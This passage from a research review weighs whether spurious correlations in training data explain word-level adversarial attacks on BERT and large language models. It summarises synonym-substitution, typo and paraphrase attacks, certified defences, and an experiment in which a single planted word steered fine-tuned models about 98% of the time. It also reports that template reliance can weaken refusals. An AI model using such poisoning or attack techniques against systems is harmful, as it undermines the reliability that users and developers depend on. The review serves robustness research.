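The mathematics explains why averaging works. If the signal and the relevant content are independent once the label is known, the signal shifts the model's log-odds by

λ(s) = log [ P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) ].

This is the same log-ratio that Kuleshov and colleagues used to measure how spurious a word is. With a 95–5 split, λ is +2.94 for one gender and −2.94 for the other. Suppose the rest of a biography gives "attorney" a probability of 90%. The model then gives it 99% for one gender and 32% for the other. The average is 66%, which is too low but still favours the right answer.

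Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights give the best possible ranking, though the probabilities may be wrong. They also estimate better weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text, and use these weights only when they pass a set of reliability checks.

The researchers themselves put the spurious association into the fine-tuned models, so they know the cause. When they neutralise the signal, much of the damage disappears. That makes this a cleaner experiment than any of the defences against TextFooler, but it doesn't include an attacker searching for words. The method requires the researchers to know the signal and list its values in advance. It should cancel the effect of changing the gender in a biography, but it wouldn't help against a change from "film" to "films" unless someone had already listed that pair.

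### Finding out which signals a model uses

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for signals and then check whether a model really uses them. In the version from August 2026, the process works as follows:

1. A large language model reads unlabelled training examples and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code. One such pattern is true when the hypothesis contains a negation.
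2. The code runs on 5,000 training examples. A pattern stays in if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in the rest.
3. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer, and a second language model checks the result.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly after the edits, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

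On MultiNLI, the first step produced 625 candidates, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Edits that reduced the word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

The tenth pattern had the strongest association with a label, but the test did not show that either model used it. A correlation in the data may not always affect the model, or the test may have missed an effect, because it had only 27 edited pairs, too few to detect a moderate one reliably.

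The results for sentiment are more relevant to synonym substitution. BERT used none of the five patterns tested on SST-2 and none of the eight tested on IMDB, and the edits changed its predictions by less than one point on average. TextFooler, a synonym-substitution attack, still cuts BERT's accuracy on IMDB from about 90% to under 14%. This would be strong evidence against the explanation if the method had shown that BERT uses no spurious signals on these datasets, but it only ruled out the patterns tested.

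It doesn't show that, because every pattern it found on these datasets consisted of sentiment vocabulary, such as "excellent", "stupid" or "not enough". These words are relevant to the task, and the method didn't test accidental associations like the one between "definitely" and positive reviews. The result does suggest that BERT copes well when a careful editor rewords an opinion. If so, TextFooler's success must depend on finding unusual replacements, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that random substitutions seldom change BERT's answer.

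The test also can't show that a pattern is irrelevant. On a dataset of online comments, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points, more than removing any other pattern, but insults are good evidence of toxicity. Mentions of race or ethnicity are better candidates for spurious signals, and removing them lowered the probability by 46 to 49 points. These effects are upper limits, because the edits often removed several patterns at once.

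Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to debias the models. A variant of product-of-experts training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. Their main tests used HANS, other inference datasets and the online comments. They didn't run a word-level attack on the debiased models, so no one has yet combined the best available method for confirming that a model uses a signal with a test of whether removing the signal stops attacks.

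### What a working defence can show

When a defence works against a new attack, its training must have changed something the attack depended on. It is harder to tell which change mattered, because the most successful methods change several things at once. The information bottleneck discards rare details along with weak associations, and Zhao and colleagues' training makes the model treat synonyms alike. Hauser and colleagues' training on random replacements has the same ambiguity. All three methods should help against unfamiliar words as well as spurious ones.

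Knowing which attacks stop working could provide better evidence of whether spurious signals cause the failures than the overall success rate. Suppose researchers debias a model against a list of words associated with particular labels and attack it again. If spurious signals were the cause, attacks that had inserted words from the list should now fail, while those that had inserted equally rare words with no such association should still succeed. Training a second model the same way with a random list of words would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra training alone.

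A failed defence is hard to interpret unless researchers also measure what the model has learned. Serrano and colleagues' reweighted models still relied on the words that the weights were supposed to balance. Product-of-experts training can discourage only the signals that its limited model picks up, so the main model may still learn others.

Planting a signal, as Matton and colleagues did, would avoid much of this uncertainty. Researchers could take two synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", and edit a set of reviews so that "film" appears in 95% of the positive ones and 5% of the negative ones. A second set would use the two words equally often under both labels. TextFooler could then attack a model trained on each set, and the difference in accuracy under attack would measure how much damage the planted signal does. If the attack succeeded almost as often against the second model as against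 the first, even a strong spurious signal would add little to the weaknesses the model already had.

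## Whether the explanation holds for large language models, 2023 to 2026

A BERT sentiment classifier learns its task from one collection of labelled reviews, so researchers can count how often each word appears with each label. A large language model learns mainly from general text and is given its task in a prompt. It may never have trained on that task, or it may have trained on it in several datasets that its developers haven't published. Researchers therefore usually have no word counts to compare with a successful attack.

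Spurious signals could enter a large language model at several stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. During instruction tuning, it learns to act as an assistant from sample requests and replies. A company may fine-tune the model further on its own labelled data, and a user may put worked examples in the prompt. The habits of the people who write or choose the texts could bias any of this material. Chance correlations should matter less in pretraining, where the collection can run to trillions of words, except among very rare words.

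Spurious signals are also harder to define for large language models. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, point out that in next-word prediction the whole vocabulary is the set of labels. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is favourable but relevant to who made the film, and the same model has to handle both questions.

### Word-level attacks on exam questions

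In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) ran BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest new words, on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They also ran DeepWordBug, which misspells words. BAE could change the question and the instructions but not the four answer options, and it had access to the probability the model gave each option. The table shows accuracy before and after each attack, and how much BAE's altered questions lowered the accuracy of the other two models.

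| Model attacked | Before | BAE | DeepWordBug | Drop in the other two models (BAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 47% | 5 and 6 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 59% | 8 and 9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 61% | 5 and 6 points |

Changing words did at least as much damage as misspelling them. But Dubrovsky and colleagues concede that word replacements can alter the meaning, and people accepted only 3% of BAE's replacements in a study by Hauser and colleagues. Some of the "wrong" answers may be right for the altered question. The scoring could also exaggerate the damage, because each model had to reply with a single token, and any reply other than A, B, C or D counted as an error. One alteration turned "Answer:" into "note", which could easily stop a model from replying with a letter.

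Most of the damage didn't transfer to other models. In a further run, the attack on Mistral-7B kept only changes that the other two models still handled correctly. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen2-7B's stayed the same and Llama-3.1-8B's rose by two points. Some attacks evidently exploit something specific to one model. That would be evidence against a shared spurious signal if the three models had trained on the same data, but nobody outside the companies that built them knows how much their data overlap.

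Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, calculated instead how many word changes a system can certainly withstand. Their system makes 1,000 versions of a text, each with some words kept and the rest replaced by similar ones. It discards versions whose meaning seems to differ from that of the main group and takes a majority vote over the language model's answers to the others. If the text has n words and each version keeps s of them, an attacker who changes d words can shift an answer's share of the vote by at most

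γ · [1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)].

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n, so the expression in brackets is the probability that a version keeps at least one changed word. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the answers are more stable. The winning answer is safe if its lead is more than twice this limit. Suppose a ten-word text keeps two words per version and γ is 1. The largest possible reduction in a lead is then 76 percentage points for two changes and more than 100 for three. An answer that leads by 80 points is therefore safe against two changes but not against three.

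With ChatGPT-3.5 answering, the guarantee covered an average of 1.58 changed words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The guarantees apply to the voting system, not to ChatGPT-3.5 by itself. ChatGPT-3.5 was also already an old model. The proof assumes that two texts with the same kept words produce the same version after replacement. This may not hold when the system replaces words with synonyms, because a changed word has different synonyms.

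### Misspelt words and diverted attention

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, but used typing errors and filler words instead of synonyms. The typing errors affected one word in ten, and each either replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapped two letters. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and school maths.

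| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Fillers such as "um" and "you know" never lowered an open model's accuracy by more than two points on any of the four benchmarks. Extra words apparently do little harm when they aren't chosen to cause errors.

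Zhu and colleagues explain the effect of typing errors without referring to spurious signals. A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces, which then draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism it uses to take in information from other parts of the text.

In one experiment, four models attempted misspelt GSM8K problems while parts of their internal state were restored from the correctly spelt version. Restoring only the attention pattern made three of the models clearly worse, and restoring only the content of the tokens clearly helped just one. With both restored, three of the models recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy. Misspellings therefore seem to lower accuracy through the combined effect of broken tokens and diverted attention.

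Some of the lost accuracy on maths may arise because the errors change the problem itself. When a swapped-letter error changed a number, the answer went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. If 48 becomes 84, a model that correctly solves the new problem has not made a mistake.

Broken tokens could also explain some of the synonym substitution attacks that others attribute to spurious words, because a rare synonym such as "odoriferous" may well split into unusual pieces. But two checks on Llama-3.3-70B suggest that the explanation is only partial. Replacing words with others that sound the same broke up no words and left accuracy on GSM8K at 93% to 94%, compared with 95% on the original problems. Swapping characters that a scanner might confuse broke up more words than typing errors did, yet accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. Apparently the pieces must be unfamiliar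 as well to cause failures. The explanation also doesn't account for attacks that change "film" to "films", since both words are common.

The first of these checks also shows that replacing whole words at random can be nearly harmless, as Yang and colleagues found for BERT. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in small models that predict the next word of Wikipedia passages. When 5% of the text was changed, GPT-2's average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, rose from 3.92 to 4.21 for synonyms, 4.67 for random words and 5.91 for typing errors. This comparison exaggerates the relative harm of typing errors, because changing 5% of the characters affected many more than 5% of the words.

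Chan and colleagues also used gradients to choose the most damaging replacement tokens. These did more harm than random tokens in the same positions in all six models tested (four sizes of GPT-2 and two small versions of Qwen2.5). Searching for replacements therefore still makes an attack more damaging, but neither study checked whether the damaging words had misleading associations in the training data.

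### Rewording the whole question

Many tests of recent models reword the question without searching for damaging synonyms. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write versions of benchmark problems and another to check that the answer stayed the same, which left about 20 versions per problem. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% of the original problems but only 38.0% in every version. For Phi-4, the figures were 93.4% and 38.2%. The lower figures resemble accuracy under attack, since a model gets no credit for a problem if it fails on any one version.

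Adding blank space alone made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, which suggests that some answers are fragile whatever the change, so not every failure points to a meaningful weakness. The eight models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording did the most harm. Shared spurious signals would produce such agreement, but so would rewordings that lose information. The most harmful kind split a problem into a series of smaller questions, and Phi-4's response to one of these was that it had insufficient information. Thakur and colleagues didn't have people check the altered problems, so it's hard to say how often such a response was justified.

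Memorised benchmark questions are another possible cause. If a model has seen a published question with its answer, the exact wording becomes a spurious signal, and rewording removes it. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often get a paraphrase right after failing the original, which memorisation can't explain. *Magenta* (2026) used problems from AIME 2026, a maths competition held too recently for many models to have memorised it. K2-Horizon-375B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% on paraphrased problems, and K2-Horizon-7B's fell from 80% to 70%. The competition normally has 30 problems, so the larger model probably got one fewer right and the smaller model three fewer.

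High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine leading models on equivalent restatements of mathematical theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time but consistent on only half of the theorems, while DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and consistent on 82%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding a red herring to graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 points, whether or not the models reasoned by default. This change is closer to Jia and Liang's distracting sentence than to synonym substitution.

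*Spurious Prompts* leaves the question unchanged and searches for instructions about tone, ritual or persona that raise accuracy without mentioning the task. With such instructions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% with a standard instruction to reason step by step. The standard prompts may have been a weak comparison, since the model scored 54% on GSM8K with one of them, and part of the gain could come from answers in a format that the scoring accepts. The instructions that worked also depended heavily on the model and benchmark, so a correlation common to many models' training data is an unlikely cause.

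### A word planted in the fine-tuning data

Researchers can link a failure to training data by planting a correlation in the data or by tracing one that was already there. Planting one, as Matton and colleagues did when they tied gender to occupation, shows that a model *can* learn a spurious signal and fail because of it. Showing that this happens in the models people use requires tracing a correlation that occurred naturally.

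Mateos Salles and colleagues planted a single word in training texts and fine-tuned models on them with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one experiment, they inserted a date into every training text that had one of two labels, then inserted dates into all 25,000 test texts. A model trained without the dates gave the first label to 14,003 test texts. A model trained with dates in the first label's texts gave that label to 24,686, and one trained with dates in the second label's texts gave the first label to only 512.

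This amounts to a one-word attack with a known cause, and it worked about 98% of the time. The researchers saw the same pattern in models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Grammar checkers and paraphrasing didn't reliably remove the planted words from the training texts.

But the planted signal was much stronger than most natural ones. Mateos Salles and colleagues measure a word's strength by how uncertain the label remains once the word is known. With two equally common labels, this uncertainty is 1 bit for a useless word and 0 for a perfect clue such as the date. In unaltered IMDB reviews and a set of common-sense questions, most words barely reduced this uncertainty.

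This result is limited evidence against the spurious-signal explanation because the researchers excluded words found in fewer than 50 texts. The words that TextFooler inserted into Yelp reviews appeared a median of 19 times in the training data, so a similar filter would remove many of the words that attacks use.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied spurious signals from syntactic templates, their term for frequent sequences of parts of speech, rather than from individual words. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If training questions about geography often follow this pattern and other questions rarely do, a model could learn to respond to the pattern instead of the meaning. In their opening example, the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"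 follows the same pattern and still gets the answer "France".

They count a template τ as spurious for a subject area d when P(τ | d), its frequency in texts on that subject, is much higher than P(τ), its frequency overall. The logarithm of P(τ | d) / P(τ) is again PMI, here between a sentence pattern and a subject rather than a word and a label.

For a controlled test, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. The training set had 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or which genre a work belongs to. Each type of fact had its own template, such as "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]" for countries. The wording was deliberately vague so that no word would indicate the subject area.

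The test then varied the sentence in five ways:

- keeping the exact wording
- replacing words with synonyms
- replacing words with antonyms
- putting in random words with the same parts of speech
- paraphrasing the sentence, which changes the template

Each version appeared with the facts it was paired with in training and with facts of another type, such as a country fact in the genre template. The table shows how often the model gave the expected answer, first with the usual template and then with one from another subject area.

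| OLMo-2 size | Exact wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% → 42% | 91% → 40% | 90% → 41% | 24% → 25% | 53% → 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% → 51% | 91% → 43% | 90% → 49% | 22% → 27% | 75% → 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% → 40% | 93% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 13% → 24% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy roughly halved when the template came from another subject, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Antonyms made little difference with the usual template, which suggests that the models relied little on the sentence's meaning.

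Random words in the same sequence of parts of speech, however, reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on the template should do well with random words too. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of these results. The models probably relied on both grammatical pattern and familiar wording.

The vague sentences also make some of the errors debatable. If a sentence says only that a place has "an established relationship" with something, many completions are reasonable. In training, the template was the main clue to which relationship the sentence meant, so a model that used it had learned part of its task.

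Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same reliance in models they hadn't trained. They used FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that inserts examples from existing datasets into fixed templates. The templates differ between datasets, so the link between template and task occurs naturally. The next table shows accuracy when synonyms replaced some of a template's words, again for the usual template and then for another.

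| Model | Sentiment of tweets | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these two datasets. Shaib and colleagues therefore call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They didn't test reasoning models. They also report that reliance on sentence patterns can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

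A more basic problem with this second test is that the researchers didn't know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they inferred it from the model's answers. If the model answered an example correctly with a template's exact wording, they treated that template as the usual one for the example. Otherwise, they treated it as one from another subject. A model that succeeds with a template will probably also succeed when synonyms replace a few of the template's words, and one that fails will probably fail again. Some of the drop would therefore appear even if the models had learned no link between template and subject. The sample may also have been tiny, since Llama-4-Maverick's accuracies on tweets are all multiples of a sixth or a ninth.

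The controlled experiment is the stronger evidence, but it doesn't explain synonym substitution. TextFooler replaces words with others of the same part of speech, which leaves the template intact. In the OLMo-2 experiment, substituting synonyms within the usual template lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Relying on sentence patterns may even protect a model from synonym substitution while making it vulnerable to paraphrase.

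### Shared words inside the model

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked at the numerical representations that models build of a sentence. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared many of its words but meant something else. If a, p and d are the representations of the three, the model passes when

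distance(a, p) < min(distance(a, d), distance(p, d)).

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often placed the distractor closer than the paraphrase. The effect weakened in the later layers but didn't disappear. Versions with and without instruction tuning behaved much the same up to about the middle layers, so Rizwan and colleagues suspect that the reliance on shared words comes from pretraining. They didn't test this by changing the pretraining data.

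Jia and Liang described models with this fault as overly stable. The fault would help explain why a red herring with familiar wording misleads a model. It is a poor explanation of why synonym substitution works, because a text with two or three new words still shares most of its words with the original, so it should get a similar representation.

### Correlations found in real instruction data

The best evidence on natural correlations comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). They studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all the data they used to turn it into an assistant. Developers assemble such data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can learn to treat a dataset's style as a cue for that behaviour.

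Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a request used formal vocabulary but didn't ask for code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the model's training data, and 85% of these uses come from a single coding dataset. To trace the behaviour, Murray and colleagues retrieved the 1,000 training replies most similar to the unwanted code and counted the features of the corresponding requests. Elaborate, formal vocabulary appeared 831 times.

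In another case, about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples have a user asking when someone invented something they didn't, such as James Watt and the aeroplane, and a reply correcting the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test whether these examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of them, or added examples that accept true claims. These models rejected true claims less often, but still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

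Here the fourth prediction holds for a correlation that nobody had planted for an experiment. Unlike in a word-level attack, the signal was the form of the question rather than a word that an attacker could swap.

A comparison with a second model supports the same conclusion. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often skipping its reasoning, and its performance fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the baseline, changed only slightly. If the new style had simply made the questions harder, both models should have done worse.

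They also found similar behaviour in models whose training data is unpublished: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When they asked Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They searched for prompts that would trigger unjustified contradictions of this kind, producing 75 for each model. Of these, 52% worked on Haiku 4.5, 23% on GPT-5.1 and 9% on Opus 4.5. Because the prompts came from a deliberate search, these rates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The behaviour looks like Tülu 3's, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it has the same kind of cause without access to the training data.

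Small changes of wording only slightly reduced the failures the search had found, so the signals behind them must be broader than a single word and hard to remove or add by swapping a synonym or two. Names may be an exception. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that correlations such as the one between surname and nationality lead models to make confident errors, which confidence-based detection methods miss.

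The word "elucidate" would allow a more direct test of synonym substitution. Researchers could send Tülu 3 pairs of requests that differ only in whether they say "explain" or "elucidate", and count how often each produces unwanted code. They could repeat the test on a model trained without the coding dataset, or with "explain" replacing "elucidate" throughout it. If the difference disappeared, they would have traced a failure under a one-word substitution to a natural correlation in the training data. Outside researchers could compare the two wordings on GPT-5.1 or Claude, but could not repeat the test with changed training data.
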